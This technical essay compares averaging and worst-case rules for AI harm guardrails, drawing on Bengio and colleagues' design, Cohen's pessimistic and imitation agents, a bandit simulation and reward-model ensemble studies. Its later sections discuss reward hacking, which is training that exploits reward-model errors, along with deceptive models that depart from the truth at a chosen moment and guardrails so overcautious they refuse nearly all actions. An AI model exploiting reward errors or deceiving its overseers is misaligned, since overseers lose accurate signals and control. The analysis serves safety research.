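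In the valve example, the divisor is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. The bound is 0.0287 ÷ 0.0125 = 2.3 for action A and 0.04 ÷ 0.0125 = 3.2 for action B. Since no probability exceeds 1, neither bound is informative. The bound that Bengio and colleagues derived from the largest single product fails for A because of the same divisor.

The worst-case rule gives a bound without dividing by 0.0125. At the same failure probability of 0.05, the true harm probability is at most 0.90 for A and at most 0.04 for B. B's bound is more useful because it is below the tolerance of 0.05, so the engineers can open the old valve with a guarantee. To certify any action at that tolerance using the average alone, they would need an average below 0.05 × 0.0125 = 0.000625, and B's average is 64 times that.

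Under both rules, keeping the guarantee means blocking more actions as the number of hypotheses grows. With a million equally likely hypotheses, the divisor is 0.00000005, and the averaging tolerance would have to fall to 2.5 in a billion, which would block even actions with small, well-understood risks. The worst-case rule can keep its tolerance of 0.05, but α must then be below 0.00000005, so even a hypothesis that the data have almost refuted can block an action.

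The worst-case rule avoids the divisor because it uses each hypothesis's harm probability separately. An average of 0.04 could mean that every hypothesis gives a harm probability of 0.04, or that harm is certain under a hypothesis with a weight of 0.04 and impossible under the rest. Averaging hides this difference, and a lower tolerance only makes the guardrail refuse the action in both cases.

### The valve with the lower risk

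The difference matters for safety only if it is right to treat the two valves differently. A supporter of averaging can say that the worst-case rule treats them the wrong way round, because it allows B, with a 4 percent probability of leaking, and refuses A, with a 2.87 percent probability. The table shows what would happen if all 10,000 plants with the same pressure readings opened A or if they all opened B.

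| True hypothesis | Plants | Expected leaks from opening A | Expected leaks from opening B |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ (repair sound) | 6,000 | 6 | 240 |
| h₂ (repair sound) | 2,500 | 5 | 100 |
| h₃ (repair sound) | 1,200 | 6 | 48 |
| h₄ (repair failed) | 300 | 270 | 12 |
| All | 10,000 | 287 | 400 |

If the operators must open one of the two valves to control the pressure, following the worst-case guardrail causes 113 extra leaks. People who live next to one of these plants and know only the readings would want the operators to open valve A.

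The gap can be much larger. Suppose an action has a harm probability just above 0.05 under a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01, and no risk under any other. Its average harm probability is just above 0.0005, but the worst-case rule rejects it. Another action with a harm probability of 0.05 under every hypothesis passes, although its average is almost 100 times as high. With a plain cut-off, this ratio can approach 1 ÷ α when every hypothesis is plausible, so lowering α makes the possible reversal worse.

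Supporters of the worst-case rule reply that B meets the tolerance whichever hypothesis is true and A does not. At the plants where the repair failed, A leaks in nine openings out of ten. The preference for A also depends on the engineers' prior of 0.25 for the failed repair, a number they chose for lack of a better one. If that prior had been more than about 0.32, with the rest split equally, A would have had the higher average. B would be within the tolerance whatever the prior.

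This reply explains why the worst-case rule allows B, but it does not make 0.90 a good estimate of the danger of A. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They ask whether a rule can avoid underestimating harm without "massively" overestimating it, and note that some simple hypotheses might classify harmless actions as harmful no matter how much data the system has.

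### Every possible truth, or the average over the prior

The two sides want different guarantees. With the worst-case rule, the actions it allows are probably within the tolerance whichever hypothesis is true. Averaging keeps harm within the tolerance only on average over the worlds the prior describes, so it permits much more harm in some worlds as long as there is less in others.

*CIVeX* (2026) describes a check for AI agents that compares several candidate causal diagrams of how an agent's action would affect a computer system. It allows the action only if the lower confidence limit for the benefit is at least zero under every diagram. If the true diagram is among the candidates, the chance of allowing a harmful action is at most a chosen error rate. This holds for any number of diagrams because the action must pass under all of them. If passing under one diagram were enough, the check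 would have to divide the error rate by the number of diagrams to give the same guarantee.

*CORA* (2026) limits the average rate of harm from agents that operate mobile phone apps. The method scores the risk of each proposed action and uses past actions with known outcomes to set the highest score at which the agent may still act. With 999 past actions and a harm limit of 1 percent, the cut-off may let through at most nine harmful ones. If new actions come from the same mix as the old ones, at most 1 percent of them on average will be both harmful and allowed. This guarantee would still hold if half the actions on 2 percent of the phones were harmful and none on the other phones were.

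Each guarantee implies a weaker version of the other. For a single proposed action, the probability that an averaging guardrail allows it and harm follows is at most C over worlds drawn from the prior. This probability is the prior-weighted sum of the probabilities under each hypothesis, so under the true hypothesis it is at most C divided by that hypothesis's prior. For the valves, this limit is 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.20. If the true hypothesis had a prior of 0.01, the limit would be 5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

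Whatever the true hypothesis is, if α is low enough for its prior, the plausible set under the worst-case rule excludes it with probability at most δ. When the set includes it, an allowed action has a harm probability of at most C. The chance that the guardrail allows the action and harm follows is therefore at most δ + (1 − δ) × C = 0.0975. The averaging guarantee protects fairly well against dangers that had a large prior but poorly against those considered unlikely from the start.

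### When harms recur

Averaging works best when there are many separate cases and the harms are small enough to compensate. An insurer that covers 10,000 plants with unrelated repairs can expect about 287 leaks from valve A and set its premiums accordingly, without knowing which plants will leak.

Suppose instead that all the plants used the same repair method and that the pressure readings come from a single test of it, so the same hypothesis is true everywhere. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) warn engineers that ignorance about a model can make random events dependent on one another, and that they may miss this if they treat the ignorance as chance. If every plant opens A at the same time, the expected number of leaks is still 287, but there will be about 10 to 50 leaks with probability 0.97 and about 9,000 with probability 0.03. Opening B everywhere would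 cause about 400 leaks under every hypothesis.

If every leak is equally harmful, A is still the better choice on average. If 9,000 simultaneous leaks would overwhelm the emergency services, a supporter of averaging can define the harm as "more than 1,000 leaks". This has a probability of 0.03 if all the plants open A and practically zero if they open B, so an averaging guardrail with a tolerance of 0.01 would refuse A and allow B. But the limit has to apply to the whole policy, as it does in the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, because the estimate for each plant is 0.0287 whether or not the plants share a hypothesis.

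Repeated use at a single plant can favour A. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that when failures tend to occur together, treating them as independent overstates the chance of at least one failure and understates the chance that everything fails. The figures for ten openings are as follows.

| Valve and method of calculation | At least one leak in ten openings | A leak at every opening |
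|---|---|---|
| A, assuming independent leaks | 0.25 | practically 0 |
| A, averaging over the four hypotheses | 0.047 | 0.010 |
| B, whose leaks are independent | 0.34 | practically 0 |

An operator who wants to avoid any leak should therefore prefer A by a wide margin, although the worst-case guardrail blocks A every time and allows B every time. An operator whose plant could survive one leak but not ten should prefer B, unless they can stop after the first leak.

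Stopping matters because people can learn from harm they survive. If the plants that share a repair method opened A at ten sites first, a failed repair would cause about nine leaks, and the other plants would keep their valves shut. The expected total would fall from 287 to about 17, compared with 400 for B. A worst-case guardrail would forbid this trial too, because its estimate for each opening is 0.90. An inspection would be better still, but some uncertainties can't be resolved that way.

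### When harm cannot be undone

No such trial is possible if a single leak would poison a town. Harm that severe and irreversible calls for a low tolerance under either rule, so the lack of a trial is not enough to justify the worst-case rule. At a tolerance of 0.001, which suits a plant next to a town, an averaging guardrail refuses both valves. A worst-case guardrail that kept its tolerance at 0.05 would allow B, which has a 4 percent chance of killing the town.

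The worst-case rule has a more specific advantage when the prior may be wrong about a catastrophe. If the contractor's repairs fail more often than the engineers assumed, the engineers can compare the number of ordinary leaks with the forecast after a few hundred openings and correct their prior. They can't build such a record for catastrophes, because the first one may leave no chance to make a correction. The average then depends on a prior that nobody can check in time, while the worst-case bound requires only that the true hypothesis have a large enough prior for the chosen α.

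This advantage is small when every action has a low understood risk, since an averaging rule with a very low tolerance would also stop the dangerous ones. It is larger when people must accept some understood risk to get anything done, as in surgery or running a chemical plant, but must also avoid dangers they cannot measure. But if every available action has some understood risk and refusing is also dangerous, the supporter of averaging again has the better argument, because blocking A then sends the operators to B.

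## How the cut-off and the division of hypotheses change the worst case

### One failed repair or a hundred loose bolts

Merging or splitting hypotheses doesn't change the posterior average, but it can greatly change the worst-case estimate. This is because the plausibility threshold applies to each hypothesis separately, and a hypothesis's weight depends on how finely the possibilities are divided.

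Suppose the engineers think a valve repair is as likely to have failed as to have held. The valve cannot leak if the repair has held, but has a 0.90 probability of leaking if it has failed. The repair fails if any one of 100 bolts comes loose. One engineer writes a single hypothesis, "the repair has failed", and a more thorough colleague writes a separate hypothesis for each bolt.

| List of failures | Weight of each failure hypothesis | Average | Worst case at α = 0.01 |
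|---|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| One hypothesis per bolt | 0.005 | 0.45 | 0 |

On the longer list, no single loose-bolt hypothesis counts as plausible, so the worst-case estimate is 0. At a tolerance of 0.05, a worst-case guardrail using this list opens the valve, while an averaging guardrail keeps it shut. The worst-case rule is supposed to be the more cautious one, but here it is less cautious because an engineer added detail that has no bearing on the danger.

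Merging hypotheses can also lower the estimate. In the original valve example, merging h₃ and h₄ gives one hypothesis, "the repair is less than perfect", with a weight of 0.15 and a harm probability of (0.0006 + 0.0270) ÷ 0.15 = 0.184. The worst-case estimate for action A then falls from 0.90 to 0.184. Merging all four hypotheses gives 0.0287, the posterior average, so averaging is equivalent to applying the worst-case rule to a single merged hypothesis.

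The loose-bolt example is consistent with the guarantee for the worst-case rule, because an α of 0.01 does not meet the guarantee's condition. If each bolt hypothesis also had a prior of 0.005, a failure probability of 0.05 for the guarantee would require an α below 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025. At α = 0.0002, all 100 bolt hypotheses pass the cut-off and the estimate is 0.90 again. Supporters of the rule can therefore argue that anyone who splits a hypothesis must also lower α.

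But the hypotheses can always be split further. Someone could divide each loose-bolt hypothesis by how far the bolt has turned, and the threshold would have to fall again. If the angle varies continuously, no exact angle has a positive weight, so the theorem does not apply. It requires a numbered list of hypotheses with a positive prior on the true one. Rounding the angle to the nearest degree would restore the list, but the size of α would then depend on how finely the angle was rounded.

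### Two ways to draw the plausible set

The plain set contains every hypothesis with a weight of at least α. In the set that Bengio and colleagues published, a hypothesis's weight only has to be at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all likelier ones. For the loose bolts, the two sets contain the same hypotheses, but only narrowly, because the first bolt has a weight of 0.005 and would need 0.01 × 0.505 = 0.00505 to enter the published set.

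The published cut-off is α times a combined weight of at most 1, so it never exceeds the plain cut-off of α. Every hypothesis in the plain set is therefore also in the published set, and the highest harm probability in the plain set cannot exceed the highest in the published set.

The plain set has the same guarantee as the published set. If α is low enough, the plain set contains the true hypothesis with probability at least 1 − δ, by Ville's inequality. The extra members of the published set can raise the estimate but do not strengthen the theorem, so the plain set gives a bound at least as tight.

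The two sets differ when the evidence does not strongly favour any hypothesis. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses each have a weight of 0.001, and α is 0.01. No hypothesis reaches the threshold, so the plain set is empty. In the published set, the n-th hypothesis passes if 0.001 ≥ 0.01 × n × 0.001, which holds for n up to 100. The set therefore keeps 100 hypotheses, but all 1,000 are tied, and the definition allows the designers to choose among them arbitrarily, for example by the order in which they numbered them.

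Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 hypotheses give an action a harm probability of 0.90 and the others give it zero. The average is 0.009. With the same evidence and hypotheses, the estimate from the published set is 0.90 if at least one of the ten is among the 100, and zero otherwise. If the hypotheses were numbered at random, it would be 0.90 about 65 percent of the time.

An empty set has no highest harm probability, so designers who use the plain set have to decide what the guardrail does when the set is empty. Refusing is the safer choice. If α satisfies the condition of the guarantee, the plain set can be empty only if bad luck has pushed the true hypothesis below α or the true hypothesis was never on the list. Operators would want to know about either. The published set always contains the likeliest hypothesis, so operators who use it never get this warning. With 1,000 equal priors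 and δ = 0.05, the condition requires an α below 0.00005. Both sets then contain all 1,000 hypotheses, so their order no longer matters.

Splitting is much less of a problem for the set that Cohen and Hutter use for their pessimistic agent, which has to cover a share β of the total weight. With β = 0.95, the set contains the sound repair and 91 of the loose bolts, so the worst-case estimate is 0.90. In general, the average can exceed the estimate by at most 1 − β, because the excluded hypotheses together have less than that much weight.

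The drawback of a set that must cover 99 percent of the weight is its size. It would contain 991 of the 1,000 equal hypotheses, and more than 990,000 of a million. A guardrail would have to search all of them for the one that gives the highest probability of harm. The plain set and the published one can each hold at most 1 ÷ α hypotheses, which is 100 at α = 0.01.

### How small the threshold has to be

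The loose bolts example needed an α of 0.0002, but a system that reasons about the world at large would need a far smaller one. Under the prior that Bengio suggests, a true hypothesis of L bits has a prior of 2^(−L), and α must be below δ × 2^(−L).

| Length of the true hypothesis | Prior weight | Upper limit on α at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 bits | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
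| 50 bits | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 100 bits | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 4 × 10⁻³² |

A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of plain text, which is very little for a complete account of how the data arise. A neural network can take trillions of bits to write down.

The length of a hypothesis also depends on the programming language used to describe it, and changing the language can change how long hypotheses are relative to one another. In their paper on imitation learning, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to choose the language. If a hypothesis takes 100 bits in one language and 130 in another, the second language requires a threshold about a billion times lower to include it. Cohen and colleagues also say they have no general guidance on estimating the prior of the true model.

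The problem is smaller if the system first watches a mentor act alone, as Cohen and Hutter suggest. If half the weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, one observation nearly doubles the weight of the true model. A hundred such observations could lift a 100-bit hypothesis to a weight of around 0.5, and an α of 0.02 would then be low enough. But Cohen and colleagues also describe a case where many rivals each disagree with the true model at only one step, and each at a different step. Every observation then removes one rival, and the weight of the true model barely rises.

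Watching also helps least with the dangers that the worst-case rule is meant to catch. Suppose valve B behaves normally until the temperature falls below −10°C and then leaks, and all the observations come from warmer days. If the clause about cold weather takes 30 bits to describe, a rival hypothesis without it starts out about a billion times as probable. Both predict the same observations, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. However long the engineers watch, the weight of the true hypothesis stays below about 10⁻⁹, and α has to be below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

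### False alarms that no record can refute

A threshold low enough to keep the true clause about cold weather also keeps a great many false ones. Cohen and colleagues show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such clauses add little to a program's length. Anyone can take a program that predicts the data and add an exception that changes its behavior after a certain event. This adds only the length needed to describe the event and the new behavior, plus a small constant. Until the event happens, the original and altered programs make identical predictions, so the data provide no evidence for one over the other.

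Suppose the true hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe and has gained nearly all the weight. A hypothesis that adds an untested exception to it, using e extra bits, then has a weight of about 2⁻ᵉ. With a cut-off of α = 4 × 10⁻³², every such exception of up to 104 bits is still plausible.

One such exception is that valve B works as usual until a particular second and leaks at every opening from then on. Naming any one second in a ten-year period takes about 28 bits. If the rest of the clause takes 40, the total is 68 bits and the weight is about 3 × 10⁻²¹, which is almost 100 billion times α. So at every second of those ten years, there is a plausible hypothesis under which opening valve B will cause a leak. The worst-case estimate is therefore always close to 1, and the guardrail never opens the valve, even if the valve has a long, well-documented record.

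An opening without a leak would rule out the exception for that second, but not the exceptions for later seconds. A guardrail that refuses every opening does not produce even this evidence.

More experience reduces the problem slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that simple events keep happening for the first time. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows over time more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which constantly meet unprecedented road conditions despite their developers' enormous datasets. Each new event brings exceptions that no earlier observation has tested.

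The worst-case approach is overcautious for the same reason that it is safe. The twin hypothesis that stops Cohen and Hutter's agent from causing unprecedented events is false, but their proof needs it. Likewise, if a guardrail's threshold on weight is low enough to include a real danger with a 30-bit description, it also includes every imaginary danger that fits the data and has a description no longer than that. There could be about a billion of these.

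Averaging avoids this paralysis, because an exception with a weight of 3 × 10⁻²¹ adds almost nothing to the estimate. But exceptions with small weights can matter when an agent seeks them out. As Cohen and colleagues show, a Bayesian prediction of a trusted person gives a little probability to simple behavior that the person would never show. After a new event, an agent that has to stay close to the prediction can switch to such behavior while diverging only slightly from it. The size of the divergence depends on how long a description the exception needs, and it grows only very slowly with more training data.

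### Grouping hypotheses by what they predict

The most direct remedy for splitting is to treat hypotheses with identical predictions as one and add up their weights. Otherwise the list may contain the same hypothesis many times, since adding bits that do nothing to a program gives a longer program with the same predictions. Bengio and colleagues' theorem for dependent data does not require the hypotheses to be distinct. Merging does not help with the bolts, however, if each loose bolt affects the pressure readings slightly differently.

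A looser approach groups hypotheses by the harm probability they give the proposed action. The estimate is the highest p for which the hypotheses with a harm probability of at least p have a combined weight of at least α. For the loose bolts, this gives 0.90 whether the engineers list one failure or 100. The estimate is a percentile of the kind earthquake engineers use, the 99th when α = 0.01.

This estimate is never lower than the one from the plain set, because a single hypothesis with a weight of α or more reaches the cut-off by itself. The guarantee therefore still holds under the same condition on α. The average can exceed the estimate by at most α, because the hypotheses with a harm probability above the estimate have a combined weight of less than α.

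Grouping does not show that a larger α would be safe. The prior of the whole group, 0.5 for the 100 bolts together, would permit an α of 0.024 at δ = 0.05. Ville's inequality would then protect the group on average, but dilution within the group could leave individual members with no protection. Suppose that two of the bolts, when loose, always produce the same reading as a sound repair, and that the other 98 never do. After that reading, the two loose-bolt hypotheses have a combined weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.0196. This is below 0.024, so the estimate falls to zero. At a plant where one of these two bolts is loose, the guardrail would always open the valve, and nine openings in ten would leak.

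### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Bengio suggests replacing complete hypotheses with partial explanations, like the cautious stories that people tell themselves about what could go wrong. "The repair has failed" is a partial explanation because it leaves open which bolt is loose and everything about the world outside the plant. Its weight is the total weight of all complete hypotheses in which the repair has failed, so it can be far larger than the weight of any one of them. If 20 bits are enough to describe the danger, an α just under 5 × 10⁻⁸ might be small enough, instead of 4 × 10⁻³². Bengio and colleagues add that partial explanations could remove the need for a single hypothesis that describes the whole world correctly.

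They list deriving such bounds as an open problem. One difficulty is that a partial explanation does not determine a harm probability. "The repair has failed" may cover failures that always leak and failures that never do, so getting a harm probability requires averaging over them. The result again depends on how detailed the explanation is. A vague explanation, such as "the repair is less than perfect", has more weight and a lower harm probability, while a detailed one can have a harm probability of 1 but very little weight.

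The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues uses partial explanations but averages over them. Its predictor assigns probabilities to individual statements in ordinary language. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes a small set of relevant statements, and the system averages its predictions over them. Averaging removes the need to set a plausibility threshold, but a small sample can miss a dangerous possibility. If the Explainer drew ten statements purely in proportion to their probability, it would miss a possibility with a weight of 0.03 about 74 percent of the time. The design therefore relies on the Explainer to propose the relevant statements.

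### Asking a mentor

A mentor can break the deadlock over valve B by opening it, because an opening without a leak refutes the exceptions that predicted one. For the imitator that copies a trusted person, Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of asking for help falls towards zero, but their limit on the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is enormous. With two possible actions, a 100-bit true model and α = 4 × 10⁻³², it is about 10¹²⁶. The limit can be far too high in easier cases. For the travel agent with half a million possible models, it is more than 10⁵⁰ if the models start with equal weights, but the imitator asked only 487 times on average in the simulation.

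*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 online post announcing the imitation paper, led to a long discussion of this number, in which one commenter described a hard case with N equally probable hypotheses and N decisions. At each decision, a different hypothesis disagrees with all the others about which action is catastrophic. That hypothesis is wrong at every decision except one, where it is the true hypothesis. The system cannot tell which decision that is, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions is therefore proportional to 1 divided by the prior probability of the true hypothesis, or about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit hypothesis.

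Michael Cohen agreed that no method could do better in that case but thought the case unrealistic. He expected most rival models to be wrong about almost everything at first, so early observations would quickly eliminate them. The remaining rivals would match the true model perfectly until one chosen moment, and the number of questions would depend on their weight relative to the true model's.

The two disagreed about that ratio, and neither had a proof. The commenter thought it could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, since a difference of 100 bits would not be surprising between models a trillion bits long. Cohen expected the true model to be shorter, because a deceptive model has to compute the truth and also determine when to depart from it. The commenter replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts, for example if it generates that part from a compressed form.

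Another participant sketched a method that asks less often. It assumes that the misleading hypotheses have a total prior of at most ε and that the true hypothesis has a prior of at least t. In the simplest version, each hypothesis predicts one of two answers. The system gives the answer with more weight behind it if the lead is greater than ε, which the misleading hypotheses cannot produce by themselves, and otherwise asks. At first, each question removes about half of the remaining weight, and later each removes at least one hypothesis, so the total number of questions is roughly log(1 ÷ ε) + ε ÷ t. With ε = 0.001 and t = 0.00001, that is on the order of 100. The method replaces the worst case with a weighted vote and a safety margin, but designers would have to know ε and t, which the participant admitted would not be easy.

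Even if the system asks few questions, this remedy requires a mentor who can recognise the danger and enough time to wait for an answer. The first commenter in the discussion worried that many systems built this way might all stop and ask at the same time.

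## What experiments comparing the rules found

### A slot machine that explodes

The valve example compares the rules on a single decision, but a guardrail in use makes many successive decisions, and its refusals change what it learns. Bengio and colleagues tested the rules under these conditions by simulating a bandit, a standard test problem named after slot machines. At each step, an agent pulls one of several arms, trying to collect as much reward as possible while learning which arms give high rewards.

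This bandit has ten arms, and each arm has some of ten possible features, which the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and each reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The simulation picks the arms' features and the hidden list by coin flips at the start of every episode. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, so each list is a hypothesis with a prior of about 0.001. Because the arms share features, a reward from one arm is also evidence about the others.

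The harm is an explosion, which ends the episode. The machine explodes when a reward exceeds a limit of about 4.1, which the researchers set to the average reward they expected from the best arm. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous, as in a business whose profits conflict with safety. An arm with an average reward of 2 causes an explosion on about 1.7 percent of pulls, compared with 13 percent for an average of 3 and 45 percent for an average of 4.

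An episode has at most 25 pulls and ends early if the guardrail blocks every arm. The agent prefers arms with a higher expected reward but does not always choose the best one. It is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an arm whose expected reward is 2 points higher than another's.

Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. The first uses the averaging rule, and the second uses the worst-case rule with various values of α. The third uses the variant that needs no α and takes the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm probability. The fourth "cheats" by using the true hypothesis, so the explosions that still occur under it are due to chance alone.

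| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True hypothesis | Almost none at small C, many at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with averaging |
| Averaging | None at small C, frequent at larger C | Generally lower than with the true hypothesis |
| Worst case, α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely refuses an arm | Higher up to a point, but falling at C = 0.1 as early explosions cut episodes short |
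| Worst case, middling α | Similar to averaging | Similar to averaging |
| Worst case, α near 0 | Few, even at larger C | Low, because it refuses almost every arm |
| Largest product | Few | Low |

At intermediate values of α, agents using the worst-case guardrail sometimes earned less and exploded more often than agents using posterior averaging, and sometimes did better on both measures.

### Why the cautious guardrail earned so little

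The first pull explains much of the result. Before the agent has seen any reward, all 1,024 lists are equally probable, so a worst-case guardrail with an α below 0.001 keeps all of them, including the list in which every feature gives a reward. It therefore treats an arm with three features as if all three gave a reward, while the averaging guardrail assumes that about half of them do.

| Number of features the arm has | Averaging estimate before the first pull | Worst-case estimate before the first pull |
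|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.068 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.81 |

At a tolerance of 0.1, averaging allows arms with up to four features, and the worst-case rule allows arms with up to two. Most arms have more than two, so in about 57 percent of episodes the worst-case guardrail refuses all ten arms at once, and the episode ends with no explosion and no reward. Averaging does this in less than 1 percent of episodes. The largest-product variant starts out as cautious as the worst-case rule, because when all the weights are equal, the largest product belongs to the list with the highest harm probability.

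Experience corrects the worst-case estimate slowly. If a false list overstates an arm's average reward by 1 point, it takes about nine pulls of that arm, on average, to make the false list 100 times less probable than the true one, and an episode has only 25 pulls.

With a lower tolerance C, averaging can be as cautious as the worst-case rule, at least at the start. At C = 0.01, averaging allows arms with up to two features on the first pull, the same arms that the worst-case rule allows at C = 0.1. Comparing the guardrails at the same C therefore makes the difference between them look larger than it is. A fairer comparison would adjust C for each guardrail until they all have the same number of explosions, and then compare the rewards.

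The guardrail that uses the true hypothesis also allows many explosions at C = 0.1, because small risks add up over an episode. Bengio and colleagues note that if every pull had a harm probability of 0.1, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls would be about 0.93. Even an arm that explodes on 1.7 percent of pulls would explode at least once in about 35 percent of full episodes. To keep an episode's risk below 5 percent, C would have to be about 0.002.

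The simulation suits averaging because the hidden list is drawn from the prior and, with only 1,024 hypotheses, the computer can calculate the posterior exactly. Bengio describes the simulations as toy settings for this reason. Under these conditions the averaging rule is calibrated by construction, so the results don't show how the rules would perform if the prior were wrong.

The measure of success also favors averaging, because a mean over 10,000 episodes can hide the cases the worst-case rule is meant to guard against. When all ten features yield reward, an arm with four features explodes on 45 percent of pulls, but averaging estimates its risk at 0.068 before the first pull and allows it at C = 0.1. That hidden list comes up in about ten of the 10,000 episodes, so even an explosion in every one of them would add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. Explosion rates for each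 hidden list would better test a guarantee that holds for every hypothesis separately.

In an explosion, the agent also loses only the rewards it would have earned in the rest of the episode. The simulation can show how much reward the agent loses under each guardrail in exchange for preventing an explosion, but whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the explosion is.

### How often the worst-case estimate was high enough

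In a second test, Bengio and colleagues checked the guarantee by counting how often the worst-case estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. The agent chose arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no refusals and no explosions to end them early.

The theorem's condition on α implies a minimum for this frequency. Since the true hypothesis has a prior of 1 ÷ 1,024, the minimum is

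1 − 1,024α.

The theorem guarantees a frequency of about 95 percent at α = 0.00005, but only 49 percent at α = 0.0005. Once α passes about 0.001, the formula gives a negative number and the theorem guarantees nothing. In this bandit, the guardrail rejects almost everything at the values of α that have a guarantee, while the intermediate values, at which it performs about as well as averaging, have none.

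The observed frequency was well above the proven minimum at the larger values of α, but only because of the less dangerous actions. When Bengio and colleagues looked at actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimates with a large α were usually too low. The high overall frequency therefore doesn't show that designers can safely choose a much larger α than the theorem allows.

Both results can be true because of the mix of arms. About 78 percent of arms have an average reward of 3 or less, and therefore a harm probability of 0.13 or less. A rule that underestimated the risk of every more dangerous arm and overestimated the risk of all the others would still be "high enough" 78 percent of the time. But overestimating the risk of a safe arm doesn't necessarily make anybody safer. The errors that matter are those where the estimate is below the tolerance but the arm's true risk is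 above it.

Choosing arms at random also leaves out the effect of seeking reward. A reward-seeking agent favours arms with high expected rewards, which in this bandit are the dangerous ones, so it would encounter the underestimates more often than a random agent does.

### Reward models as competing hypotheses

Two studies from late 2023 compared similar rules for combining several language models that disagree. Neither tested guardrails, and their models were very small by current standards.

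Developers often train a language model on scores from a reward model, a second network trained on human choices between pairs of answers. Training exploits the reward model's mistakes, so past a certain point the answers keep getting higher scores while their true quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, with each model serving as a hypothesis about what people want. The mean score corresponds to the averaging rule with equal weights. The minimum corresponds to the worst-case rule, because a low reward is the bad outcome.

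Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean of several reward models' scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores. For example, suppose all five reward models give answer X a score of 2, while four of them give answer Y a score of 1 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 9. The mean is 2 for X and 2.6 for Y, so Y ranks higher because of the one mistaken score. The minimum is 2 for X and 1 for Y, and with a penalty of half the variance X stays at 2 while Y falls to −2.5, so X ranks higher under both of these rules.

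The variance penalty can also go wrong. If the four lower scores for Y were 3 instead of 1, every reward model would prefer Y to X. The minimum and the mean would then both choose Y, but the variance penalty would cut Y's score to 1.3 and choose X. It penalizes an unusually high score even if the other scores are good.

Because human raters are expensive, Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in their place to measure true quality. It had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. It also labelled the training data for the smaller reward models, which had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In some experiments the researchers reversed 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. The five reward models in each group had the same training data but different random seeds.

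The first test was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest combined score. Coste and colleagues took n as high as 12,500. For reward models of 44 million parameters, all three ways of combining scores raised the final quality over a single reward model, by up to about 30 percent when the labels were clean and up to about 75 percent when a quarter of them were wrong. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization in either case. The mean showed some with noisy labels, because one reward model that scores an answer too high is enough to raise the mean.

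The second test trained the language model by reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for drifting away from the original language model, with a weight of 0.01, removed the rest without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the quality of the answers fell. With noisy labels, the mean performed best at a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the minimum. Similarly, in a guardrail, a stricter limit elsewhere can make up for some of averaging's lack of caution.

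Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five reward models' scores differed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of the scores rose about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean, but only about 20 percent when it trained with the variance penalty. Training on the mean had led the language model towards answers that some reward models scored too highly.

### When the mean did better

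Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research reached a less favourable view of the minimum in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They used preferences from real people instead of a gold model, and they varied the reward models more thoroughly. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, with different random seeds, and then turned each into a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

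On ordinary test data the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. On new answers they often disagreed, especially if they came from different original language models. When two such models each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Several hypotheses had fit the data equally well, and their differences showed only in a search for high-scoring answers.

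Eisenstein and colleagues then combined five reward models and used best-of-n sampling, with n = 64 for summaries of online posts and n = 32 for dialogues with an assistant. The table shows how often the chosen answer beat one from the original language model, as judged by a larger reward model. The five reward models in each group came from different original language models.

| Task and size of reward models | Single model | Mean | Mean minus one standard deviation | Minimum |
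|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 0.685 | 0.721 | 0.731 | 0.727 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 0.792 | 0.850 | 0.847 | 0.841 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 0.853 | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.883 |
| Dialogues, 220 million | 0.727 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.741 |
| Dialogues, 770 million | 0.759 | 0.792 | 0.779 | 0.776 |
| Dialogues, 3 billion | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.797 | 0.792 |

Every way of combining reward models beat the single model, and the mean beat the minimum in five of six comparisons. For the largest reward models, the minimum kept about two thirds of the mean's advantage over a single model on summaries and about a third on dialogues. Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum worse overall, but the cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with the smallest reward models on summaries. They suggest that the scores vary more in that setting, so a cautious rule can make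 more difference.

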